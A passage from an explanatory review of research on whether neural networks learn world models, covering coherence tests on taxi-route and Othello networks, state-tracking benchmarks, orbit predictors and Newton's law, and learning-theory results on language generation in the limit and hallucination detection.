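Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello when they applied the metrics to the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the coherence test, scoring 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When they replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones, 97% of the random-game network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the championship network's.

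### Seating puzzles

General-purpose language models did badly on a related test. Three people sit in three seats, and the prompt gives clues such as who sits in seat 1 or how far apart two people are. The state is the set of arrangements that the clues allow. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" allow the same single arrangement, so a model should judge any further statement the same way after either pair of clues.

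GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, yet its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the highest compression precision of the eight models, at 0.53. Each score was based on up to five further statements per state, and one conflicting pair of verdicts counted as failure. If conflicts were independent, a precision of 0.21 would mean GPT-4 contradicted itself on about 27% of the statements. That is still a high rate for a puzzle with at most six arrangements, which the model could have listed.

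### What a low score measures

The same all-or-nothing scoring affects the taxi results. With 30 continuations per pair, a network would score 0.50 if each continuation had only about a 2.3% chance of failing, independently of the others. The scoring may therefore make the random-walk network look worse than it is. It doesn't explain away the shortest-path network's score, which was only 0.14 even with ten continuations per pair.

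The results also depend on ε, since at ε = 0.01 a turn with probability 0.011 after one opening and 0.009 after the other counts as a contradiction. When Vafa and colleagues lowered ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 in a smaller set of trials, the random-walk network's compression precision rose from 0.46 to 0.79, while its distinction precision stayed at 1.00 and its recall fell slightly to 0.97. At one in a million, compression precision reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because the network now accepted nearly everything. They conclude that no threshold makes the network coherent, which is strictly true, although the random-walk network comes fairly close at 0.0001. The shortest-path networks scored below 0.40 on all three measures at that threshold.

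Distinction has a further problem when the training routes were chosen for a purpose. A driver with a perfect map who always took the shortest route would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction. The metric would count that turn as rejected, which would lower both precision and recall. Compression avoids this problem because the shortest route from a given intersection doesn't depend on how the driver got there. The compression scores and the detours are therefore better evidence against the shortest-path networks.

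Training on random walks, which are more varied than shortest paths, makes the network's map much more coherent. The quantity of data is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the network trained on noisy shortest paths had ten times as many routes as the one trained on plain shortest paths, and many more parameters, but did no better on the compression test. Random walks include all kinds of wrong turns, so they also show which moves are possible after a wrong turn.

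Changes to training also help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression but slightly lower distinction precision on the shortest-path data when a network learns to predict several tokens ahead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from making the network deeper, although its test routes were at most 50 steps long, half the original limit.

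### A good map and a lost driver

Outputs alone can't show whether a network has a bad map or has a good one but loses track of its position on it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) therefore examines the activations of the original random-walk network.

The researchers computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the activations recorded there and subtracting the overall average. At layer 18 of 48, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network uses them, the researchers took a taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the direction for its actual intersection, and added the direction for another intersection from which a different turn would reach the same destination. In 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the new intersection 93% of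 the time. It never did so without the edit, and edits with random intersections worked only 8% of the time.

The random-walk network also encoded the streets. Probes could predict where a move would lead for 89.2% of legal moves at intersections they had not been trained on. The network therefore passes the tests of encoding and use, and Vafa and colleagues' phrase "very far from recovering the true street map" is too strong for what it contains.

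Most of the network's errors come from misidentifying the taxi's current intersection. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for a wrong one can become stronger, and the network may then propose a turn that is legal only at the wrong intersection. This was most common when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 5.4% of all situations in long generated rides, but accounted for 57% of the rides that left the map. They made up only 0.1% of situations in rides like those used for training.

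Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of openings from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the network encoded the correct shared intersection after both openings. When the researchers moved the destination farther away without changing the openings' routes, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The metric had mostly detected problems that arose later, during the continuation.

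Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and success in their detour test from 63% to 72%. These improvements are only partial, so a weak position signal at that layer may not fully explain the failures.

The network can correct some errors in tracking the taxi's position. It infers the position from several earlier steps, so an error often disappears after a move or two. Many errors are also harmless because intersections with the same legal exits have similar representations. But the network can't revise a direction it has already output, and strengthening the representation of the correct position requires someone who already knows where the taxi is.

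The original conclusion still holds for the shortest-path networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the plain version and 17.1% in the noisy one, and both networks almost always failed the detour test. The 91% and 92% from the earlier probes were averages over ordinary routes, which count busy intersections many times. This may explain much of the gap.

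All of this requires the true map for comparison. For less neatly defined domains, Vafa later worked with another group on a different method, the 2025 inductive bias probe.

### Keeping track of a world in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4's score of 0.21 shouldn't be used to judge current models. Newer benchmarks measure different things, so their results can't be compared with that score, but the leading models handle simple changes of state well on these benchmarks and fail on longer or more complicated ones.

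*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on long lists of changes to variables, which a few lines of code could track exactly. The models did well when each change simply set a variable to a new value, in which case a model can search for the latest assignment and ignore the rest. When a change added to the old value or swapped two variables, the earlier steps mattered too, and performance fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

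The smaller open models in the study also failed on coherence. They were far more accurate when a problem was in one familiar format than when the same sequence of changes was written as instructions for filling in a spreadsheet.

*LEAPS* (2026) compared thirty models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and even the strongest had much more trouble tracking states than recalling information. Models can also fail to use information they recall. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) reports long conversations in which a model could still repeat a constraint set earlier but wrote answers that broke it. This evidence is limited to 125 test cases per model, judged by other language models.

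Some 2025 results are more encouraging. According to *From Word to World* (2025), language models trained on how text-based environments change can keep a coherent state over long interactions if the training covers enough kinds of behaviour, which agrees with the advantage of random walks. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applied versions of compression and distinction to the neurons of networks that write out intermediate steps. Sequences activated largely the same neurons when they led to the same state, and different neurons when they led to different states.

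*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of the recent tests. Eight models received a story in instalments and had to update an explicit record of the people, objects and events in its world. In one scene, a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to get in. A model's record can correctly show the gate as open but omit the handover of the card.

The benchmark therefore scores required events and structures separately from the causes, order and timing that should connect the events. On nine shared cases, the models completed 69% to 81% of the required items but satisfied only 51% to 74% of the relations. Qwen-3.8-Max scored highest on both. When the models had to build most of the world themselves, the average pass rate for causal relations fell from 68% to 36%. Programs checked the relations between events, but a language model judged whether the events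 had taken place, so some of these scores may be wrong.

A second set of tasks asked the models to predict how a simulated world would change, and software compared each prediction with the exact result. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls both for changes a model missed and for changes it wrongly predicted. For predictions 48 time units ahead, no model reached 0.25. When Chen and colleagues gave the models only loose descriptions of the rules, scores for unaided prediction dropped to between 0.03 and 0.15. That drop is weaker evidence against the models, because nobody could derive exact values from rules that leave them out.

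Under those loose descriptions, scores for unaided predictions fell steadily, from 0.27 at the start of a run to 0.04 at the end. When the software returned the true changes after each action, scores fell only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.39. The models could use outside corrections, but without them their predictions drifted away from the true state of the world.

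## Planetary orbits: has an accurate predictor learned Newton's law?

The taxi networks only had to produce directions. A network with a world model should also help answer kinds of questions that its training did not include. The history of astronomy has a well-known example of the difference between these two abilities.

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. An astronomer who fits an ellipse to past observations, and knows how the planet's speed varies along it, can predict future positions very precisely. But the ellipse doesn't explain why the planet moves this way, and it answers no questions beyond the path. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies:

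F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Combined with Newton's laws of motion, this formula yields Kepler's ellipses. It also answers questions that the ellipses can't, such as how strongly the Sun pulls on Jupiter, or where a planet would go if a passing star disturbed it.

### Asking an orbit predictor for forces

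Keyon Vafa, who led the Manhattan study, tested whether a network makes the same step from Kepler to Newton. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), he, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the coordinates at regular intervals as sequences totaling 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

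On solar systems outside the training data, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation the predictions account for. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is. The predicted positions are new facts, but of the same kind as the training data.

Forces were a new kind of output for the network. Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned it on our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems of one star and one planet. To find out what law these predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions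 each.

| Sample | Formula found for the force (up to a constant factor) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them don't include the distance. For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle", a simple procedure that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar labelled examples. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law all five times, so the search program could find the law when the predictions followed it.

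Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table is weak evidence for that. All five samples were drawn at random from one fine-tuned network's predictions on one test set, so they had no systematic differences for the network to respond to. The formulas look like failed fits. The planets' masses, m₁, are at most a thousandth of the Sun's, so in solar masses the second formula is practically a constant. The third and fourth put a number in the hundreds or more inside a sine, so the result changes erratically with tiny changes in mass. Probably no simple formula fitted the predictions, and the search returned whatever did slightly better than the rest. The results still count against the claim that the fine-tuned network applies Newton's law.

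The oracle also had an unfair advantage, because a light planet follows the same path whatever its mass, so m₁ can hardly be inferred from the positions. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Only r changes within a system, so one label is enough to determine the constant. More convincingly, they trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with more similar masses, in which both bodies visibly move. The formula this time was m₁ / exp(r), which is still wrong.

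### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network might fail to predict it for some incidental reason. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, which uses a few examples to measure a network's inductive bias. This is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others when the data fit several. If a network has learned a world model, its bias should favour functions that depend only on the state.

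Their simplest example is a lattice, a line of five positions. A sequence starts at position 1 and consists of moves to the right (R), moves to the left (L) and pauses. "R" and "R, R, L" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The test then has five steps:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Draw 100 sequences and label each according to the state it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pre-trained network on these examples.
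4. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies, and compare their predictions for pairs of sequences.

The probe doesn't score accuracy, because a state missing from the examples has no correct label that the network could infer. It scores only agreement between pairs. If x and x′ are two sequences and m(x) is a copy's prediction for x, then, before rescaling,

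respecting states = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ lead to the same state),

distinguishing states = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that they lead to different states).

The two scores have to be read together, as with compression and distinction in the Manhattan study. The researchers rescaled them so that 0 means no information about the state and 1 is perfect. This is a version of the coherence test, applied to what a network learns next rather than to what it already outputs.

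An orbit's state is continuous, so the researchers used random linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities as labels. They compared the distances between the network's predictions with the distances between the oracle's. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The table shows results for the lattice and Othello. An LSTM is an older type of network that keeps a running summary, updated after each token, which suits the lattice well.

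| | Lattice: respects states | Lattice: distinguishes states | Othello: respects states | Othello: distinguishes states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer without pre-training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Pre-trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Pre-trained LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The pre-trained transformer's top prediction was legal every time on the lattice and 99.9% of the time in Othello. Yet by these scores, the transformer pre-trained on Othello was slightly worse than one that had not been pre-trained on any games.

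That is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to report which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time with pre-training and 75.4% without it. The pre-trained transformer also did better on two similar questions, so pre-training had clearly given it something useful about the board. The researchers emphasise that networks with better probe scores tended to do better on these tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but pre-training improved the transformer's results on the tasks while lowering its probe score. One possible reason is that the probe gives unrelated labels to boards that differ by a disc or two. A network that treats similar boards similarly would score worse on the probe, even though treating them similarly is sensible when the question is which colour has more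 discs.

### States with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also asked what the networks use if they don't use the full state. Next-token training rewards a network for predicting which tokens can come next, so the network might group states that allow the same next tokens. On the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow a move left, a move right and a pause. In Othello, two different boards can have the same legal moves.

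To test this, the researchers split the score for distinguishing states into one for pairs with different legal moves and one for pairs with the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.63 on the first and 0.46 on the second for Othello, and 0.71 and 0.63 for the lattice. All five types of network showed the same pattern. The researchers also fine-tuned a network to output the Othello board itself. It often got discs wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one.

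The networks must encode more than this grouping. After one more move to the right, a sequence at position 2 can go right again, but a sequence at position 4 has reached the end of the line. A network that had merged the two positions would sometimes predict an illegal move, and these networks didn't. Earlier linear probes had also recovered the state of nearly every square of the board from Othello-GPT's activations. The networks probably keep the distinctions that later moves require, but fine-tuning on a few examples picks up the immediate legal moves more easily.

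### Smoothness, stability and locality

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit network, starting with how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Each token starts with a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501.

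It did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained network's token representations, the probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. For coordinates spread evenly over the whole range, that R² corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", because calculating 1/r² requires knowing r. But the same network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have handled distances far better than this probe suggests. They acknowledge that the map might be stored in a nonlinear form.

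In smaller experiments with one-dimensional waves, they found that the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the predictions coarser.

The alternative is to feed in the coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to instability. When the network uses its own predictions as input, small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies off. Tokens limit this because each prediction has to be one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the earlier positions during training, while still training the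 network to predict the true next position. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every dataset size they tried. The noise also teaches the network a limited form of correction. It learns to return to a plausible orbit after a bad step, but it never revises a position it has already predicted.

Smooth and stable inputs still did not produce Newton's law. For that, Liu and colleagues had to limit how far back the network could look. Newton's laws make the next position depend on only the last two. For a short time step Δt,

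r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position as a vector and a is its acceleration, the force per unit of mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. A network that sees only two positions has to work out something like a.

The network that saw 100 positions had another option. In this dataset even the slowest planet completes an orbit within 100 steps, so the network could fit an ellipse to the history and continue along it. Linear probes for the force and for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation gave these approximate R² values:

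| Positions the network can see | Force | Ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Lengthening the window gradually shifted the network from the Newtonian pattern to the Keplerian one and improved its predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours the Keplerian pattern. The Newtonian pattern appeared when the researchers restricted the window, which removed information that would have made the predictions more accurate.

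The star has the same mass in every orbit of this dataset, whereas in the original dataset its mass ranged from half the Sun's mass to five times that. When the star's mass is unknown, two positions are not enough to predict the next one, because at least a third is needed to work out how strong the pull is. The short-window network could have learned how one star's pull weakens with distance, but not how force depends on mass.

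The probe is also an easier test than it looks. The equation above can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions, at least when the steps are short. A linear probe could compute that sum from any network whose activations contain the last two positions and the predicted next one. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the encoded force to see whether the predicted position changed accordingly, so the network passes the encoding test but hasn't been tested for use.

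### Whether an ellipse is a world model

A Keplerian model is a world model in the sense used here, because it has states and rules for moving between them. A state is an ellipse together with the planet's position on it. Kepler's second law, that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, determines the next state. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the long-window network is merely fitting curves, and that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model.

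The two descriptions contain the same information as long as the star's pull is known. The planet's position and velocity at one moment determine its ellipse, and they can be calculated from the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel. The networks differ in which quantities are easy to read from them, and presumably in how they calculate the next step.

The difference would matter if something disturbed the orbit. If a collision changed a planet's velocity halfway through the window, a network that relies on the last two positions would need only two observations after the collision to continue correctly, while a network that fits one ellipse to the whole window would mix two different orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would handle unfamiliar cases better, but they report no test with disturbed orbits. Both networks would probably fail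 if a second star were added, since neither was trained on orbits shaped by two pulls at once.

### Does fine-tuning reveal what a network represents?

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network and examined its outputs. They did not look for forces in its activations, although Liu and colleagues describe the study as finding that forces fail to emerge in the network's internal representations. Vafa and colleagues say they chose fine-tuning because they wanted to know how a model learns new tasks rather than what its activations contain. But fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, so it could destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal.

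Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this is what happened. They repeated the orbit experiment with a network of the same size and used a linear probe on the unchanged network to predict forces in 50 unfamiliar test sets. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05. For Jupiter the correlation was about −0.9, which corresponds to the Sun pushing the planet away.

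So the network probably did encode a good approximation to the force before fine-tuning. But the probe's predictions were off by about 25% on average and were poor for Venus and Uranus. The formula that symbolic regression extracted from the probe had a 1/r² term plus a remainder involving the distance and the star's mass.

The explanation for the damage is less certain. Internò and colleagues say that every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, which would let the network neglect other quantities. That fits the experiment on our solar system, but for the table of strange formulas, Vafa and colleagues drew systems from the same wide range of stars as in pre-training. Internò and colleagues also list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues selected for force vectors, and larger steps can do more damage. They write that fine-tuning erased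 speed and radius from the network, but the relevant correlations fell by only about 0.15.

Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. None of the networks had learned to predict a supernova simulation well, and a probe on the unchanged activations found almost no information about the gas's internal energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently by teaching the network to predict that energy.

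A failed fine-tuning test therefore shows that a network doesn't readily use what it has learned to give a new kind of answer, but it can't show that the information was absent. The failure still matters to a scientist who wants to estimate forces with an orbit predictor, since a force that only a specially trained probe can read doesn't help the network answer. On the present evidence, the original network encoded forces roughly and did not generalise by Newton's law when fine-tuned on them. It is not yet known whether the modified networks would do better, because Liu and colleagues evaluated them with probes and predicted positions but not with the fine-tuning test.

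### From orbits to language models

The orbit network was trained only on coordinates. Newton's law appears many times in the training data of large language models, so Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the experiment on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet around a star, with the magnitude of the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining values. They told the models that the data came from a planet orbiting the sun, but not that the values were forces.

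Anyone who guessed that the labelled values were forces could have calculated the rest with simple arithmetic, because the masses don't change within one system. In the example prompt, the planet is 27.0 units from the star at one labelled point, where the value is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. At the last point it is 25.6 units away, so the inverse-square law gives about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were still poor.

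This failure has a different cause from the orbit network's. The models could surely have stated Newton's law, so either they didn't recognize that it applied or they couldn't reliably carry out hundreds of calculations in text. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested, so it is weak evidence about current models. It would also be more informative if the models were told that the values are forces, because that would separate the two explanations.

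The researchers' comments are mainly about specialised models. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go", and Chang mentioned the hype around models built for a single field such as biology or physics.

Liu and colleagues' remedies don't easily carry over to language models either. A language model usually reads a number as a string of digits, so −26.05 and −26.06 already share most of their tokens, unlike two neighbouring bins in the orbit network. A window of two positions works for planets because recent positions contain everything needed to predict the next one. In text, the fact that determines the next word may be many pages back, and a model limited to the last few words would miss it.

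## Language generation in the limit: new valid strings without knowing the rule

The taxi networks produced valid routes without a coherent map, and the orbit network predicted positions precisely but got the forces wrong. These failures may be specific to those networks, or producing valid output may require less than knowing the rule behind it. Learning theorists have studied this question for an idealised generator with unlimited computing power, and they found that producing valid output requires much less than knowing the rule.

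### The game

In this theory, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all even numbers. The game starts with a possibly infinite list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃, and so on. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one by one. The adversary can choose any order and repeat strings, but every string in K must eventually appear. The learner can check whether any string belongs to any language on the list. It can't ask whether a string belongs to K, never sees a string labelled invalid, and gets no feedback on its answers.

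In the original version of the game, which Mark Gold published in 1967, the learner guesses after each string which language the adversary picked. The learner identifies the language in the limit if every guess is correct from some step on. Gold proved that no learner can do this even for the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. Few lists of languages allow identification, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which ones do.

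Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, changed only what the learner has to produce. After each string it outputs a string of its own, a_t, and it succeeds if there is a step t* such that

a_t ∈ K − S_t for all t ≥ t*,

where S_t is the set of strings revealed up to step t. From t* on, in other words, every output is valid and unseen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can achieve this for every countable list of infinite languages.

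"Countable" means that each language on the list has a number. This condition is broad, since such a list can include every rule that someone could write down in a fixed notation. But the theorem does need some condition, because if K could be any infinite set of integers, the adversary could never reveal a number that the learner had named, and every answer would be wrong. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) identifies which families allow generation when the list need not be countable.

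### One missing number

Suppose the language is either all the positive integers or all of them except one unknown number. No learner can always settle on which.

To defeat a learner, the adversary holds back 1 and reveals 2, 3, 4 and so on. The learner must at some point guess "all except 1", because that would be the right answer if the adversary continued this way forever. As soon as it does, the adversary reveals 1 and holds back the next number that hasn't appeared, say 50, while revealing 51, 52, 53 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "all except 50", and then the adversary reveals 50 and holds back another number. If this continues forever, the adversary reveals every positive integer, so the language is the full set, but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

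Identification fails because the list violates Angluin's condition, which requires each candidate to have a finite set of strings that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. The full set of integers has no such set, because any finite collection of numbers also belongs to "all except n" for every n outside the collection. If the full set weren't on the list, the learner could guess that the smallest number it hasn't seen is the missing one, and after some point that guess would always be correct.

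Generation is easy even when the list includes the full set. At step t, the generator names any unseen number larger than t. If the missing number is 1,000, the generator may name it during the first 999 steps, but from step 1,000 on it names only larger numbers, which are all valid. If no number is missing, every output is valid. A generator that always named the smallest unseen number could fail when 1,000 is missing, because once 1 to 999 had appeared, it would name 1,000 at every step.

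Kleinberg and Mullainathan define the closure of the examples as the set of strings that belong to every candidate language still consistent with them, so a generator can output anything in the closure without risking an error. If the language is known to be an arithmetic progression that continues upwards forever, then after 5 and 8 the closure includes 11, 14 and 17. In the missing-number game, the closure contains only the numbers already revealed, because any other number could be the missing one. The generator therefore risks an error at every step. It succeeds because only one number can ever be wrong, although it cannot determine when it has made its last error.

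Apart from the examples, this generator stores only the number of steps. It does not represent whether any number is missing, or which one. A system can therefore reach a point after which all its outputs are valid without passing the encoding test for the rule that defines validity.

### An algorithm for every list

A natural strategy is to go through an arbitrary list of languages in order and generate from the first one that contains all the examples so far. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that this can get stuck. If a language that contains all of K plus other strings comes before K on the list, no example will ever rule it out. If "all positive integers" is first, the learner would never move past it and might keep naming the number missing from K.

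Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm deliberately prefers smaller languages. They call a candidate critical if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. At step t, the algorithm does the following:

1. Take the first t candidates on the list.
2. Discard those that lack any of the revealed strings.
3. Find the critical candidates among the rest.
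4. Output the first unseen string from the critical candidate that is furthest down the list.

To see why this works, suppose K is in place z on the list. Only finitely many candidates come before it, and the algorithm discards any that lacks a string of K once the adversary reveals that string. When all of those are gone, every earlier candidate that remains contains K, so K is critical and stays critical. Critical candidates are also nested, each inside the ones before it. So once t has also reached z, the last critical candidate on the list is either K or a language inside K, and every string from it is valid.

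The table shows how the algorithm runs when the missing number is 3 and the list begins with "all", "all except 1", "all except 2" and "all except 3".

| Step | Number revealed | Candidate used | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | All | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | All | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | All | 3 (invalid) |
| 4 | 4 | All except 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | All except 3 | 7 |

From step 4 on, the algorithm uses the right language, but it hasn't conclusively identified it. If the true language were the full set, the adversary would later reveal 3, and the algorithm would switch to leaving out the next number that hadn't appeared, and so on forever. Every candidate would be wrong, but every output would still be valid because "all except n" is a subset of the full set.

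A computer may be unable to decide whether one infinite language lies inside another, so the final version of the algorithm compares only the first m strings of each candidate. It raises m until it finds an unseen string in the candidate it is using. If that candidate stops looking critical as m grows, the algorithm falls back to an earlier one. This can happen only finitely many times in a step, so the search always ends.

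### Nobody can certify the generator from valid examples

A generator that is right from some unknown point on would be more useful if someone could confirm that it makes no errors. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether an algorithm could do this. They treat a language model's outputs as a fixed set G. Their detector receives the strings of K one by one, as before, and can test whether any given string is in G. It has to settle on the right answer about whether G contains any string outside K.

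A generator that names every positive integer never errs if the language contains them all, and errs exactly once if one is missing. The adversary can use the same trick as before. It holds back a number until the detector reports an error, which the detector must eventually do because the number might really be missing. Then it reveals the number and holds back another. Every number eventually appears, so the generator never erred, but the detector reported an error infinitely many times.

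Karbasi and colleagues prove that, in general, a countable list allows hallucination detection in the limit if and only if it allows identification. They do this by converting a detection algorithm into an identification algorithm, and vice versa.

- A detector can be built from an identifier. Feed the examples to the identifier, take its current guess as the true language, and look for outputs of the model that fall outside it. The search covers the first t possible strings at step t, so it eventually reaches any error there is.
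- An identifier can be built from a detector. Treat each candidate language as if it were a model's output and run a copy of the detector on it. The guess is the first candidate that contains all the examples and that the detector clears. The examples eventually rule out earlier candidates that lack part of K, and the detector rules out those that contain too much.

Detection becomes possible for every countable list once errors are labelled. Suppose the adversary goes through all possible strings, valid and invalid, and labels each one correctly. The detector reports an error as soon as a string labelled invalid is among the model's outputs, and reports none until then. In the missing-number game, a single label marking 1,000 as invalid is enough for the detector to report an error in the generator that names every integer.

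The impossibility result is about judging a whole generator. Judging a single statement is easy in the limit, by labeling it "invalid" until it appears among the examples and "valid" from then on. This method is eventually right about every statement because every valid string appears sooner or later. But it is useless for finding new facts, since it labels every new statement "invalid".

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert feedback, particularly on errors, is "fundamentally necessary" for automated detection. Their theorems show only that valid examples alone are not enough for most lists. A program that applies the rule itself, such as software that lists legal chess moves, can recognise errors without labelled examples. The positive result is also less practical than it sounds, because it requires every invalid string to eventually get a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues leave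 open how many labels would be enough and what happens when some are wrong.

### The price in breadth

The original algorithm achieves validity by moving to smaller candidate languages, and it may keep doing so. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a list in which each language is an arithmetic progression plus an arbitrary finite set of extra numbers. If the true language is all the positive integers, the set of numbers revealed so far plus the multiples of a million is always a candidate, and so is the same set with multiples of a billion. An algorithm that prefers smaller candidates may therefore produce valid numbers from an increasingly sparse part of the language. They compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of the outputs it should.

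Requiring a generator to cover all the unseen strings of K is too demanding. If its possible outputs were exactly those strings, anyone could combine them with the examples to recover K. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, report from earlier work that full coverage is as hard as identification.

The more useful question is how large a share of the language a generator can cover. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) proposed an answer based on density. List the strings of K in a fixed order, for example by importance, and let O be the set of strings that the generator ever outputs. The lower density of O in K is

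lim inf (N → ∞) |O ∩ {first N strings of K}| / N,

which is roughly the smallest share of the first N strings that the generator keeps covering as N grows. The original algorithm sometimes has a density of zero. The first improvement guaranteed 1/8 for every countable list, and Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, raised this to 1/2, which is the best possible.

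The generator misses half of the language mainly because its outputs have to be new, and the adversary can list about half of the strings first, even if the generator knows K. A generator that outputs C strings per step can cover C/(C + 1) of the language. Strauss and colleagues show that if the generator may repeat known strings in some fixed share of its outputs, however small, it can reach a density of 1 and still stop making errors. So by this measure, validity and breadth are compatible for every countable list of languages.

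#### Incomplete examples and occasional errors

Training data never contain every valid sentence, so Kleinberg and Wei also let the adversary withhold part of K. Generation remains possible for every countable list of languages as long as the adversary reveals infinitely many strings. If the revealed part has density α in K, the generator can guarantee that its output has density at least α/2 in K.

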